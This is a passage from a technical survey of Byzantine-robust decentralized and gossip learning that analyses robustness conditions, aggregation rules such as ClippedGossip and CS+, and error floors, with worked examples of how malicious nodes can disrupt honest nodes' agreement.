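Their main theorem assumes that the losses are convex functions of a single parameter, with bounded slopes, and that the step sizes shrink to zero. Up to b nodes anywhere in the network are malicious, but each of them sends the same value to all its neighbours. Under these conditions, local filtering guarantees that the honest nodes reach agreement if and only if the network is (b+1, b+1)-robust.

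To see why robustness is enough, let M be the highest honest value and D the distance between it and the lowest. Put the nodes above the midpoint in an upper group and those below it in a lower group. Each group contains an honest node. Since at most b nodes are malicious, robustness implies that some honest node in one of the groups has at least b + 1 neighbours outside its group. Suppose it is in the upper group. It discards at most b values below its own, so it uses at least one value from outside the group, which is at least D/2 below M. If the node gives each value it uses a weight of at least w, its new value is at most M − wD/2, plus a small gradient step.

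So one honest node has left the extreme part of the range. The proof repeats the argument with narrower and narrower groups at the two ends. After h rounds, where h is the number of honest nodes, at least one end has no honest nodes left, and

D after h rounds ≤ (1 − w^h/2) D + 2hδ,

where δ is the largest gradient step still to come. As the step size goes to zero, so does δ, and then D. The bound is extremely slow. With ten honest nodes and w = 1/5, it guarantees that D shrinks by about one part in 20 million every ten rounds. The theorem shows that agreement comes eventually, but it is no help in predicting when.

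For the converse, suppose the network is not (b+1, b+1)-robust. Then there are two groups in which at most b nodes in total have more than b neighbours outside their own group, and each group contains at least one node with b or fewer such neighbours. Suppose the nodes with more than b outside neighbours are malicious and never change their values. Let every node in the first group start at 0 and every node in the second at 10, with losses that are lowest at those values. Let all other nodes start in between, with losses that are flat from 0 to 10. An honest node in the first group receives at most b values above its own, so it discards them all and stays at 0. Honest nodes in the second group stay at 10 for the same reason.

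The proof above depends on each attacker sending the same value to all its neighbours. In a triangle of three linked nodes, let A hold 0 and B hold 10, and let C be malicious. If C has to send both the same value, A and B come to agree whatever that value is. If C can send 0 to A and 10 to B, then A discards B's value as too high, B discards A's as too low, and neither value ever changes. The proof fails here because C no longer belongs to either group. For attackers that can send different values to different neighbours, Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that (2b+1)-robustness is sufficient, which means that in any two groups, some node must have at least 2b + 1 neighbours outside its own group. This guarantee covers b malicious neighbours at every honest node, not just b in the whole network.

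### The earlier condition and its counts

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) had already given an exact condition for attackers that send different values to different neighbours, in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*. It applies to algorithms in which each honest node remembers only its current value and keeps it within the range of the honest values. The condition considers every way of removing at most b nodes and splitting the rest into three groups, L, C and R, of which only C may be empty. In each case, some node in L must have at least b + 1 incoming links from C and R together, or some node in R must have at least b + 1 from L and C together. The trimmed mean reaches agreement if this always holds, and no algorithm of this type can guarantee agreement if it fails in even one case.

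The impossibility proof supposes that the nodes in L hold 0, those in R hold 10, and the removed nodes are malicious. A node in L receives values below 0 from the malicious nodes and values above 0 from at most b nodes outside L. Its new value must be at least 0 if the low values are false, and at most 0 if the high values are false. The node cannot distinguish these cases, so it must stay at 0 forever.

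The network therefore needs at least 3b + 1 nodes, because 3b nodes can split into three groups of b, one of them malicious, leaving neither honest group large enough to supply any node with b + 1 links. Each node also needs at least 2b + 1 incoming neighbours. With only 2b, half could be malicious and half honest, and the node could not tell which half was which. If messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, Vaidya and colleagues find that these minimums rise to 5b + 1 nodes and 3b + 1 neighbours.

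A network can meet these counts and still fail to reach agreement. Suppose eight nodes sit at the corners of a cube, with links along its edges, and b is 1. There are more than 3b nodes, each has exactly 2b + 1 neighbours, and the network stays connected if any two nodes are removed. Now suppose the bottom four nodes start at 0 and the top four at 10, and each node's loss is lowest at its starting value. Each bottom node receives 0, 0 and 10, discards the 10, and stays at 0. Similarly, the top nodes stay at 10. The same split occurred in the four-node line when the link between nodes 2 and 3 failed, but here every link works and every node is honest. Vaidya and colleagues show that cubes of any dimension have this weakness. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 nodes and stays connected after the loss of any nine, but this type of algorithm cannot tolerate even one malicious node on it.

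In a second report under the same title, Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) restate the condition in a form that is easier to compare with the usual assumption of a connected honest subgraph. After any set of at most b nodes is deleted, along with any choice of up to b further incoming links at each remaining node, there must still be exactly one group of nodes whose information reaches all the others and which receives none from outside. They also show that this group must contain at least b + 1 nodes. The usual assumption covers only the deletion of nodes. The restated condition also covers the deletion of links because the filter can discard values from honest neighbours.

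Sparse networks can satisfy the condition if their links are suitably arranged. In what Vaidya and colleagues call a core network, 2b + 1 nodes are all linked to one another, and every other node is linked to all 2b + 1. For eight nodes and b = 1, this takes 18 links, compared with 12 in the cube. A ring of five nodes, each sending to the next three, tolerates one malicious node. But a ring of seven, each sending to the next five, fails the full condition for b = 2 even though it meets both counts.

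Algorithms that remember and relay earlier messages can work with ordinary connectivity of 2b + 1, so the cube is a problem for simple averaging methods but not for every method. Checking the full condition directly requires comparing an enormous number of groups of nodes, whereas conditions on eigenvalues are quick to compute.

### Agreement on what?

In the setting above, Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the honest nodes' common value ends up between the lowest and highest of their individual minimizers. If half the honest nodes have their minimizer at 0 and half at 10, the theorem allows any value from 0 to 10. If they all have the same minimizer, the range is that single point, which each node could have found alone.

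Sundaram and Gharesifard conclude that an algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when every node is honest lets a single malicious node choose the answer. The malicious node can pretend to have a different loss and otherwise follow the algorithm. If the other three nodes in the four-node line have their minima at 0, 0 and 10, an attacker that wants the answer 100 acts as if its own minimum were at 390. Nobody can detect this, because an honest node could have had that loss.

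A filter limits the attacker's influence but can also remove that of honest nodes. In one example, six inner nodes are all linked to one another, and two outer nodes are each linked to three of the six, with no inner node in common. The inner nodes' losses are lowest at 0 and the outer nodes' at 10, so the shared optimum is 2.5. If an algorithm must keep the honest nodes within the range of their minimizers whenever each has at most one malicious neighbour, it has to return 0 here even when all eight nodes are honest, so a quarter of the honest data has no effect on the answer. This is because the inner nodes cannot distinguish this case from one in which both outer nodes are malicious and every honest node's loss is lowest at 0.

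The nodes may also never settle. In another of their examples, five nodes are all linked. Three have losses that are lowest at 0, one has a loss that is lowest at 9, and the fifth is malicious. While the attacker copies the majority, the three discard the fourth node's value as extreme, and the honest nodes drift towards 0. The attacker then switches to a value above the fourth node's, so the others discard the attacker's value instead, and the honest nodes drift up again. Repeating this keeps the honest nodes moving back and forth forever, in near-perfect agreement.

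All of this is the same failure as in the last section, where the nodes converged to the optimum of the wrong objective because the mixing matrix's columns did not sum to 1. Here the attacker influences the columns and can change them from round to round.

### Models with many parameters

A neural network has millions of parameters, so the natural counterpart of the range of honest values is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the honest vectors. Filtering each parameter separately can move nodes outside this hull. For example, if three honest vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), taking the median of each parameter gives (0, 0, 0), which is outside the hull because the entries of every weighted average of the three sum to 1.

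*Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (Vaidya, 2013) proves that memoryless algorithms need at least (d+2)b + 1 nodes to reach agreement inside the convex hull of the honest nodes' starting vectors, where d is the number of entries in each vector and b is the number of malicious nodes. The proof extends the argument for single numbers. It considers (d+2)b nodes split into d + 2 groups of b, one of which is malicious. Each of the d + 1 honest groups starts at a different corner of a d-dimensional simplex (a triangle when d = 2), and the malicious nodes send each honest node that node's own value. An honest node can't tell which of the other groups is malicious, so its next value must lie in the hull of the remaining groups' values whichever group that is. Only its own corner meets this condition, so the honest nodes never move and never agree.

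Vaidya's sufficient condition also requires at least (d+1)b + 1 incoming neighbours per node. That number comes from Tverberg's theorem, by which any (d+1)b + 1 points can be split into b + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. Since b malicious points can belong to at most b groups, at least one group is entirely honest, so the shared point lies in the convex hull of honest points. The necessary and sufficient conditions do not match when d is greater than 1, so the paper leaves the exact requirement open. Both conditions are impractical for machine learning, because a model with a million parameters would need at least 1,000,003 nodes to tolerate one malicious node.

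Proofs about learning avoid this by dropping the hull. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* uses a definition that has become common. An aggregation rule that returns R is robust with constant κ if

‖R − v̄‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the honest vectors from v̄),

where v̄ is the honest vectors' mean, and the inequality must hold whichever of the vectors are honest. The output may lie outside the hull as long as it is close to the mean. In the example with three vectors, the squared distance from (0, 0, 0) to the mean is 1/3 and the average squared spread is 2/3, so the median satisfies the inequality there with κ = 1/2.

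The dimension d does not matter because squared distances add up over the parameters, so a rule that satisfies the inequality for each parameter separately also satisfies it for the whole vector with the same κ. For any d, the rule can tolerate malicious vectors as long as they make up less than half of the total. The inequality does not guarantee that a node's model is a mixture of honest models, but that guarantee was of little use for neural networks, since a mixture of good models can be bad.

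However, an honest majority does not make κ small. Suppose 7 of 16 values may be malicious, and a node receives nine 0s and seven 1s. If the 1s are malicious, the honest values have no spread, so the rule must return 0. But the honest values could also be the seven 1s and two of the 0s. Their mean is then 7/9 and their average squared spread is 14/81, while the squared error of returning 0 is 49/81. So κ must be at least 3.5, which permits a squared error larger than the honest values' average squared spread.

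### Rings that look far enough back

If nodes can choose whom they listen to, they can arrange to have enough honest neighbours. *Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) places the nodes in a ring, where they train one after another. Each node keeps the latest models from the b + 1 nodes before it, so at least one comes from an honest node even if all b attackers sit in a row. The node tests these models on a batch of its own data, picks the one with the lowest loss, takes a gradient step and sends the result to the next b + 1 nodes.

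Basil needs b + 1 predecessors and not 2b + 1 because a node does not take a vote among them. One honest model is enough if the node can recognise it. The proof therefore assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from one distribution, so that a model which is good for one is good for all. (UBAR, the rule of Guo and colleagues, can make do with one honest neighbour under the same assumption.) Under this assumption, training reduces to ordinary stochastic gradient descent that passes from one honest node to the next. For convex losses, Elkordy and colleagues prove that after T honest updates the expected excess loss of the average model is at most

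L‖x⁰ − x*‖²/(2T) + σ²/L,

where x⁰ is the starting model and x* the best one. The second term is an error floor from gradient noise.

Looking back over fewer nodes is usually enough. The nodes shuffle their order at the start, and the method fails only if S malicious nodes end up in a row, where S is the number of predecessors each node looks back over. With 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious, Elkordy and colleagues bound the probability of this at about 0.0005 for S = 10 and 0.0000004 for S = 15. Ruling it out entirely would take S = 34. The bound is 100 times the probability that a given stretch of S nodes is entirely malicious, and it assumes that the attackers' places are random. The nodes compute the order from their identifiers and a seed known to all, so attackers who could choose their identifiers could also choose their places.

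In their FedSharp paper, Sinha and colleagues examine a weakness of choosing a single model. When links are noisy, each model accumulates noise over many transmissions. If an attacker sends the average of the honest models with one parameter badly wrong, that model is less noisy than any honest one. A node that picks the model with the lowest loss then tends to pick the attacker's.

A FedSharp node therefore averages several models instead of relying on one. It compares the models of its 2b predecessors and rejects any that differs from their median mainly in a single parameter. It then ranks the rest by loss on its own data and averages the best b, which cuts the fresh noise by a factor of up to b. In simulations on a ring of 100 nodes with 33 attackers, FedSharp reached 93.5–94.9% accuracy on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, compared with 29.4–38.1% for Basil.

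Noise caused most of Basil's poor performance, since Basil rejected every malicious model under one of the two attacks and did about as badly with no attackers. FedSharp also used 66 predecessors and Basil only 10, so the gap between them is limited evidence of how well each resists attacks. Sinha and colleagues do not prove convergence, and in the worst placement exactly half the models used to compute the median are malicious, which is enough to make it unreliable. They note that 2b + 1 predecessors would restore an honest majority.

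### Choosing new peers at random

RPEL, the method in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, does not use a fixed network. In every round, each honest node requests models from s other nodes chosen at random and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Honest nodes accept only models they have requested, because otherwise attackers could send theirs to every node in every round.

The paper's example has 100 nodes, of which 10 are malicious, with s = 15 and 200 rounds. A node has an honest majority among its 16 models, including its own, if at most 7 are malicious. It draws 15 of the 99 others, so the probability of drawing 8 or more malicious nodes is

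[C(10,8) C(89,7) + C(10,9) C(89,6) + C(10,10) C(89,5)] / C(99,15) ≈ 0.0000015,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. But 90 honest nodes draw 200 times each, which makes 18,000 draws. The probability that at least one of them goes wrong is about 2.6%. Basil's nodes draw their order only once, which is why they can look at so few others. With 20 malicious nodes in place of 10, the expected number of bad draws in a run rises from 0.026 to about 31.

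For a fixed share of malicious nodes, s needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of nodes. In the paper's simulations, 30 random peers were enough to preserve honest majorities for 200 rounds in a network of 100,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious. But for the 100-node example and a 95% chance of success, the general lemma requires 428 peers, more than the network contains, partly because it also keeps the malicious share of each sample close to that of the whole network.

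The convergence proof needs more than an honest majority, because it requires κ to be below 1/6. By the argument with nine 0s and seven 1s, a sample with 7 malicious models out of 16 forces κ up to at least 3.5. In general, κ can be below 1/6 only if fewer than an eighth of the models in a sample are malicious. Honest nodes in the example above will probably keep their majorities, but the theorem does not cover that example, and only experiments support RPEL there. Where the theorem applies, its error floor is proportional to ζ² times roughly the largest malicious share in any sample. The floor does not depend on the spectral gap, because fresh random choices mix the models quickly.

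RPEL assumes that every node can contact every other and choose among them uniformly. This is not true of sensor networks with short-range radios, and it may not hold on the internet either. In large networks, a node usually knows only a short, changing list of peers, which it maintains by exchanging identifiers with other nodes. Attackers can flood these exchanges with their own identifiers. *AUPE* (2026) describes how such an attack reinforces itself in BRAHMS, a protocol for maintaining these lists. A targeted node requests more lists from malicious nodes and announces itself to fewer honest ones, so honest nodes contact it less. BRAHMS still prevents a split between honest nodes with high probability, and *Hopper* (2026) adds a step that corrects the bias in the identifiers a node receives before it updates its list. Even a moderate bias would matter for RPEL, because attackers who double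 their presence in the lists gain much of the advantage of having twice as many nodes.

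## Proofs about how well the honest nodes must be connected

RPEL's nodes pick new peers every round, so the shape of the network hardly affects them. On a fixed network, nodes have only the links they were given, and the cube example showed that having enough honest neighbours does not guarantee agreement. Agreement also depends on how easily information crosses from one part of the network to another.

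The honest subgraph must at least be connected, as we saw in the five-node network where C is malicious. He et al. prove that connectivity alone is not sufficient.

### One malicious node that imitates a hundred

Suppose A and B are cliques of 100 honest nodes each, meaning that every node is linked to every other node in its clique. One node in A is linked to one node in B, and both are linked to a single malicious node. Each honest node holds 0 or 1, and the honest nodes try to agree on the average of their values. All the nodes in A hold 0.

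The proof compares two possible worlds:

- In world 1, all the nodes in B hold 0. The malicious node acts as the entrance to a third clique, which does not exist and whose 100 nodes supposedly hold 1. The true average is 0.
- In world 2, all the nodes in B hold 1, and the malicious node imitates a clique whose nodes hold 0. The true average is 1/2.

In both worlds, the malicious node follows the honest algorithm on behalf of the clique it imitates, so clique A receives the same messages. One of A's outside links seems to lead to a clique of 0s and the other to a clique of 1s, and the nodes in A cannot tell which clique is real. They must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and any answer is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them.

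The malicious node has only 2 of the network's 9,903 links. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, the largest malicious weight δmax is 1/102, or about 1%. The attack works because the two honest cliques are so weakly connected, with a spectral gap γ of only about 0.0002.

Digital signatures would stop this attack, because the malicious node could not sign for 100 nodes that do not exist. He and colleagues do not rely on signatures, since every node would need an identifier known to all the others, and communication would grow with the square of the number of nodes.

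The proof does not establish their conclusion that the ratio δmax/γ² captures how hard the problem is. In the example, δmax is about 50 times γ, so the proof is also compatible with a much milder requirement, such as δmax below γ/2.

### Clipping the differences

ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues propose, limits how far any one neighbour can pull a node. The update is

x_i ← x_i + Σ_j W_ij clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i),

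where clip(z, τ) leaves z alone if its length is at most τ and otherwise shortens it to length τ. Suppose a node holds 5, its neighbours send 4, 7, 8 and 1,000, and it gives itself and each neighbour a weight of 1/5. A plain average would be 204.8. With τ = 3.7, the differences are −1, 2, 3 and 3.7, and the new value is about 6.5. If the node had ignored the malicious neighbour and kept that neighbour's weight for itself, it would have moved to 5.8.

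The radius τ has to balance two errors. Malicious neighbours with total weight δ can move the node by at most δτ, so a smaller radius limits their effect. But it also shortens more of the differences from honest neighbours. A difference of length a > τ is shortened by a − τ, which is never more than a²/τ, so the total loss is at most V/τ, where V is the weighted sum of the squared distances to honest neighbours. The sum δτ + V/τ is smallest when τ = √(V/δ), where it equals 2√(δV). In the example, V is 2.8 and δ is 1/5, which gives the radius of 3.7.

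Averaging shrinks the honest nodes' disagreement, and clipping errors partly undo this. He and colleagues prove that after one round

average squared distance from the old mean ≤ (1 − γ + c√δmax)² × C,

where C is the consensus error before the round and c is a constant. Their proof gives c² = 32. If there are no malicious nodes, this is the usual contraction by (1 − γ)². If the honest nodes already agree, C is zero and they stay in agreement whatever the attackers send.

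The bound guarantees progress only if δmax < γ²/32. Even in a complete network, where γ is 1, the malicious weight must be below about 3%. In the five-node network with A malicious, γ is 1/5, so δmax would have to be below 1/800, but it is 1/3. He et al. say that ClippedGossip "provably ensures robustness" when γ is 0.35 and 10% of the nodes are attackers, but their own constant gives a limit of about 0.4% for that γ.

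The best radius is also hard to set in practice, because it depends only on the distances to honest neighbours, and a node does not know which neighbours are honest. He et al. suggest an adaptive radius based on the closest neighbours, but their theorems do not cover it.

Yang and Ghaderi (2024) address this problem in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*. A node first removes the neighbours whose models are farthest from its own, one at a time, as long as their total weight stays within δmax. It then computes the radius from the remaining neighbours, clips their differences, and gives the removed neighbours' weight to its own model. In the example above, the node removes the neighbour with value 1,000, clips nothing, and moves to exactly 5.8.

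If the attacker sends 7.9 instead, the node removes the honest value 8 and keeps the malicious one. This does little harm, and the new value is 5.78. Any malicious model the node keeps is no farther away than the farthest honest neighbour, because otherwise the node could have removed more. The attacker therefore cannot increase the radius much.

Yang and Ghaderi's error bound is weaker than the one for ClippedGossip with the ideal radius. ClippedGossip's squared error is at most 4δ times the weighted average squared distance to honest neighbours, whereas their bound is 10δmax times the largest such squared distance. Their radius is also defined using expected distances, so a node has to substitute the distances it observes. Their convergence theorem still needs δmax to be of order γ², and it assumes that the noise and heterogeneity bounds hold at every node, not just on average. If 19 nodes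 have losses ½x² and a twentieth has ½(x − 10)², the average squared difference between a node's gradient and the shared one is 4.75, but the largest is 90.25, so the theorem would have to use a heterogeneity bound ζ² that is 19 times as large as the average.

### Where the error floor comes from

He et al. prove that training with ClippedGossip and momentum leaves the error floor mentioned earlier, of order δmax ζ²/γ², provided that δmax is at most of order γ². The honest nodes still come to agree, with a consensus error of order ζ²/(γ²T) after T rounds.

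The floor arises because differences in data make the honest nodes disagree. As in the proof for honest nodes, a step size η keeps the consensus error at order η²ζ²/γ². Attackers can hide within this disagreement and, each round, move the honest mean by a squared distance of order δmax times the consensus error. Since the honest gradient step has length η‖∇f‖, this push is equivalent to a wrong gradient whose squared length is of order δmax ζ²/γ². A smaller step size does not lower the floor, because it shrinks the push and the honest step by the same factor. If all honest nodes have the same data distribution, ζ is zero and this floor disappears.

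Part of the floor is unavoidable, even in a complete network. Suppose there are ten nodes, at most one of them malicious. Nine have the loss ½x², and the tenth behaves as if its loss were ½(x − 10)². If the tenth is malicious, the honest nodes all have the same loss, so ζ² = 0 and a guarantee with a floor proportional to ζ² requires the answer 0. If the tenth is honest, the optimum is 1, the squared gradient at 0 is 1, and ζ² is 9. The nodes cannot distinguish these cases, so they must answer 0 in both, and the floor must be at least ζ²/9, which is close to δζ² for δ = 1/10. Yang and Ghaderi cite a general lower bound of this order from earlier work. That bound does not include the factor 1/γ², for which He and colleagues give experimental support but no impossibility proof.

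### Robust gossip

Gaucher and colleagues separate the network from the rule that a node uses to handle suspicious messages. Their framework, robust gossip, has the update

x_i ← x_i − s F(w_ij, x_i − x_j, for all neighbours j),

where w_ij is the weight of a link, s is a communication step size and F is a robust replacement for the weighted sum. They write b for the largest total weight of malicious links at any honest node. With unit weights, b is simply the largest number of malicious neighbours that an honest node has, and not the number of malicious nodes in the whole network, as it was in the theorems about filtering.

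The rule F must be close to the sum that the node would compute from honest neighbours alone. Write z_j for the difference x_i − x_j. F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if

‖F − Σ w_j z_j‖² ≤ ρb Σ w_j ‖z_j‖²,

where both sums run over the honest neighbours, and the inequality holds whichever neighbours are malicious, as long as their weight is at most b. A smaller ρ means a better rule. The definition resembles the one with κ that RPEL uses, but it compares neighbours with the node's own model, which the node can trust, and not with the mean of the honest models it receives.

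If all honest neighbours agree with the node, every honest z_j is zero, so F must be zero. Clipping with a fixed radius violates this requirement because an attacker could still push the node by bτ. Dezhboro and colleagues also clip messages around the receiver's model, and they randomly drop links according to a trust score. They emphasise that their design keeps the rows and columns of the mixing matrix summing to 1. Clipping is compatible with this if both ends of a link use the same radius and weight, because the two clipped differences are then equal and opposite and cannot shift the honest mean.

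CS+, the rule Gaucher and colleagues recommend, chooses a new radius each time. With unit weights, the radius is the length of the 2b-th largest difference. In the earlier example, with b = 1, the differences have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 995, so the radius is 3 and the node adds up −1, 2, 3 and 3.

Among the 2b differences that reach the radius, at most b are malicious, so between b and 2b are honest. The error consists of the length that clipping removes from these honest differences and the malicious neighbours' contribution, which is at most bτ. Each clipped honest difference keeps a length of τ, and there are at least b of them, so the kept lengths total at least bτ. The total error is therefore at most the combined length of those honest differences before clipping. Since there are at most 2b of them, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ρ = 2. If exactly b of them were honest, ρ would be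 1, the best possible value, but ensuring this generally requires knowing which neighbours are malicious, so 2b is a compromise. Whether a practical rule can achieve ρ = 1 is an open question. Discarding the b farthest neighbours has ρ = 4, and so does ClippedGossip, even with its ideal radius.

### Less disagreement, but a shifted mean

Let μmax be the largest Laplacian eigenvalue of the honest subgraph, and let Q be the sum of w_ij‖x_i − x_j‖² over all links between honest nodes. If s is at most 1/μmax, one round of plain gossip among honest nodes reduces the sum of their squared distances from their mean by at least sQ.

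Robust summation adds an error at each node. By the definition above, the squared errors sum to at most 2ρbQ, because each honest link counts once at each end. The errors do the most harm when they follow the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly, and they can cancel at most s × 2ρbQ/μ2 of the progress. Averaging therefore still reduces disagreement if 2ρb < μ2.

Let θ = 2ρb/μ2. (Gaucher and colleagues call this ratio δ, but it is not the malicious weight.) With s = 1/μmax, one round has two effects:

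- the consensus error falls to at most 1 − γ(1 − θ) times its old value;
- the squared distance that the honest mean moves is at most γθ times the old consensus error.

Repeating the round drives the disagreement to zero, but the shifts in the mean can add up. In a complete network of 20 honest nodes, with b = 1 and CS+, γ is 1 and θ is 0.2. After one round, the average squared distance from the original mean is at most 20% of what it was. After many rounds the nodes agree exactly, but the proved bound on the squared distance between their common value and the original mean is 65% of the original consensus error. When θ is larger than γ, the bound for many rounds does not rule out the nodes ending up farther from the original mean, on average, than they started.

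Malicious nodes can also stall a round by sending nothing. To prevent this, a node can go ahead once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. Gaucher and colleagues show that this at most doubles ρ, so CS+ needs 8b < μ2 instead of 4b < μ2.

Choosing s with unit weights requires a bound on μmax for the whole network, whereas s = 1/2 is always safe with Metropolis–Hastings weights. A malicious neighbour could try to gain weight by lying about how many neighbours it has, but a node with d neighbours never gives it more than 1/(1 + d).

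A follow-up by Gaucher et al. (2026), *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, derives a robust algorithm from the dual form of the problem, which uses extra variables to represent the requirement that nodes agree. Its convergence guarantees cover averaging but not training.

### The limit at 2b = μ2

Gaucher and colleagues also prove that if 2b ≥ μ2 is allowed, no algorithm can guarantee, based on b and μ2 alone, that the honest nodes always end up closer, on average, to their original mean. The proof uses three cliques of m nodes each, with every node also linked to k nodes in each of the other two cliques. One whole clique is malicious, and its identity is hidden from the honest nodes.

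Suppose the nodes in clique 1 hold x, those in clique 2 report x, and those in clique 3 report y. If clique 3 is malicious, all honest nodes already hold the correct average, so clique 1 must stay at x. Clique 1 would receive the same messages if clique 2 were malicious instead, so it must stay at x in that case too.

Now let cliques 1 and 2 be honest and hold x and y. The malicious clique 3 tells clique 1 that it holds x and tells clique 2 that it holds y. Each honest clique finds itself in the situation just described, so neither moves and the error never falls. (Signed messages would expose this trick, since the two honest cliques could compare what clique 3 had told them.)

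Each honest node has k malicious neighbours, so b = k, and the honest subgraph has μ2 = 2k. The attack succeeds regardless of the size of the cliques. For example, it succeeds with m = 100 and k = 1, where every honest node has 100 honest neighbours and one malicious neighbour. The smallest case, with m = k = 1, is the triangle in which C sends 0 to A and 10 to B.

By a standard eigenvalue bound, if h honest nodes with unit weights are split into two equal halves, at least μ2h/4 links run between the halves, or μ2/2 per node. So if 2b < μ2, honest nodes in every such split have on average more links to the other half than malicious neighbours. Cubes have μ2 = 2 in any dimension, because each bottom node has only one link to the top, so they reach the limit 2b = μ2 as soon as an honest node has one malicious neighbour. The condition resembles (r, s)-robustness, but the exact relationship is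 open.

The limit is a worst case over all networks with a given b and μ2, and a particular network may do better. Suppose the honest nodes form two cliques of ten, with each node linked to a different node in the other clique, so that μ2 = 2. The only malicious node is linked to just one honest node. Then 2b = μ2, and no guarantee stated only in terms of b and μ2 can cover this network. But if the nodes know the layout and that at most one of them is malicious, they can relay every value along several separate paths and accept the majority version. Each node then receives all 20 honest values and at most one false one, which a robust rule can handle.

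### Thresholds for 20 honest nodes

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) proposes iterative outlier scissor (IOS). A node computes the weighted average of all the models it has, discards the received model farthest from that average, and repeats until it has discarded one model for each malicious neighbour it expects. Gaucher and colleagues give the condition for IOS as 8b√h ≤ μ2, where h is the number of honest nodes.

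The table gives the largest number of malicious neighbours per honest node that each condition allows, with 20 honest nodes and unit weights.

| Honest subgraph | μ2 | Limit for any method (2b < μ2) | CS+ (4b < μ2) | ClippedGossip with ideal radius (8b < μ2) | IOS (8b√20 ≤ μ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Two cliques of ten, five links per node between them | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
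| Two cliques of ten, one link per node between them | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 5 torus | 1.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cliques of ten, a single link between them | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 0.098 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a complete network, the classical limit applies, so fewer than a third of all nodes may be malicious, and CS+ tolerates just under a fifth. IOS does not meet its condition for tolerating even one malicious neighbour here, because 8√20, about 35.8, would have to be at most 20. A complete network meets that condition for b = 1 only if it has at least 64 honest nodes. The ClippedGossip column uses the analysis by Gaucher and colleagues, which allows more malicious nodes than the original analysis. With the constant of 32, ClippedGossip would have no guarantee here for even one malicious node.

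None of these guarantees covers a ring of 20 honest nodes in which even one node has a malicious neighbour, and CS+ can actually fail on such a ring. Suppose one half of the ring holds 0 and the other half holds 10, and every honest node has one malicious neighbour that always repeats the node's own value back to it. A node at the border between the halves then has differences of length 0, 0 and 10. With b = 1, the radius is the second-largest length, which is 0, so the node never moves. Even without the malicious neighbour, its two honest neighbours would give lengths of 0 and 10 and the radius would still be 0, so the defence alone stops the two halves from agreeing.

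### What the thresholds mean for training

Corollary 4.8, the training theorem of Gaucher and colleagues, combines robust gossip with gradient steps and momentum. It defines the ratio θ as 2ρ/μ2, but this should be 2ρb/μ2, as in their averaging result, Corollary 3.4. Without b, the guarantee would be the same for any number of malicious nodes, and the proof of Corollary 4.8 uses formulas from the averaging results, which include b.

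If the nodes do enough rounds of gossip between gradient steps, the error floor is of order

θζ²/(γ(1 − θ)²).

(The corollary's statement has 1 − θ without the square, but its proof and Corollary 3.4 both include it.) The required number of gossip rounds is about 1/(γ(1 − θ)), up to logarithmic factors.

With only one round of gossip per gradient step, the floor is of order ζ²/(γ²(1 − θ)²). The proof's more exact expression leaves a floor of (1 − γ)ζ²/γ² even when no node is malicious. Koloskova and colleagues proved that decentralized SGD with a suitably small step size has no such floor, so this remaining floor comes from the proof method rather than the algorithm.

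The floor for many rounds is nearly the same as that of He and colleagues. Since γ = μ2/μmax, the ratio θ/γ equals 2ρ(b/μmax)/γ², and b/μmax is the malicious weight when nodes mix with I − L/μmax. Apart from constants and the factor (1 − θ)², the floor is therefore again δmax ζ²/γ². The newer theorem covers many more malicious nodes, but it does not guarantee a better result in the cases that the older theorem already covered.

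A node with typical data that trains alone already gets the shared objective's squared gradient down to about ζ². In the complete network of 20 honest nodes, CS+ has a guarantee for up to four malicious neighbours. Leaving out constants, the floor is 0.31ζ² with one malicious neighbour, 1.1ζ² with two, 3.8ζ² with three and 20ζ² with four. So the theorem shows a clear benefit over training alone for at most one malicious neighbour. The nodes may well do better than these upper bounds, but showing that a method tolerates attacks up to a breakdown point is much weaker than showing that collaboration is worthwhile.

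### Slow starts on sparse networks

Poor connectivity also delays linear speedup, which begins only once gradient noise dominates the error. The number of rounds before this happens is called the transient complexity. For decentralized SGD with heterogeneous data and no attackers, the rate of Koloskova and colleagues implies that this number grows like 1/γ⁴.

Robust methods can be slower still. *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* (Li, Cao and Song, ICML 2026) puts the transient complexity of existing robust versions of decentralized SGD at order 1/γ⁶. On a ring of 20 nodes with weights of 1/3, γ is about 0.033, so 1/γ⁴ is about 900,000 and 1/γ⁶ is about 800 million. These figures leave out all other factors, so they aren't actual round counts, but they show how quickly the number of rounds grows.

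Li and colleagues build on Exact Diffusion, which, like gradient tracking, corrects the bias that heterogeneous data cause. Adding a robust rule to it directly can let errors accumulate. Their method, BRED, limits this by taking smaller steps when it updates the correction. When the malicious share δ is small, BRED's transient complexity is of order 1/γ², or about 900 for the ring. A version with momentum, BRED-M, reduces the part that attackers cause from δ²/γ⁶ to δ²/γ⁴.

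Changing the network can help as much as changing the algorithm. He and colleagues recommend adding random links. They calculate that a second link between two cliques of ten nodes raises γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. If the transient complexity grows like 1/γ⁶, the second link reduces it by a factor of about 40.

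## Proofs that assume all honest nodes estimate the same gradient

The error floors in the last section are proportional to ζ², so they vanish when all honest nodes have the same gradients. Several papers assume the gradients are the same, sometimes only through the wording of their unbiased-gradient assumption, where it is easy to miss.

### Unbiased for which loss?

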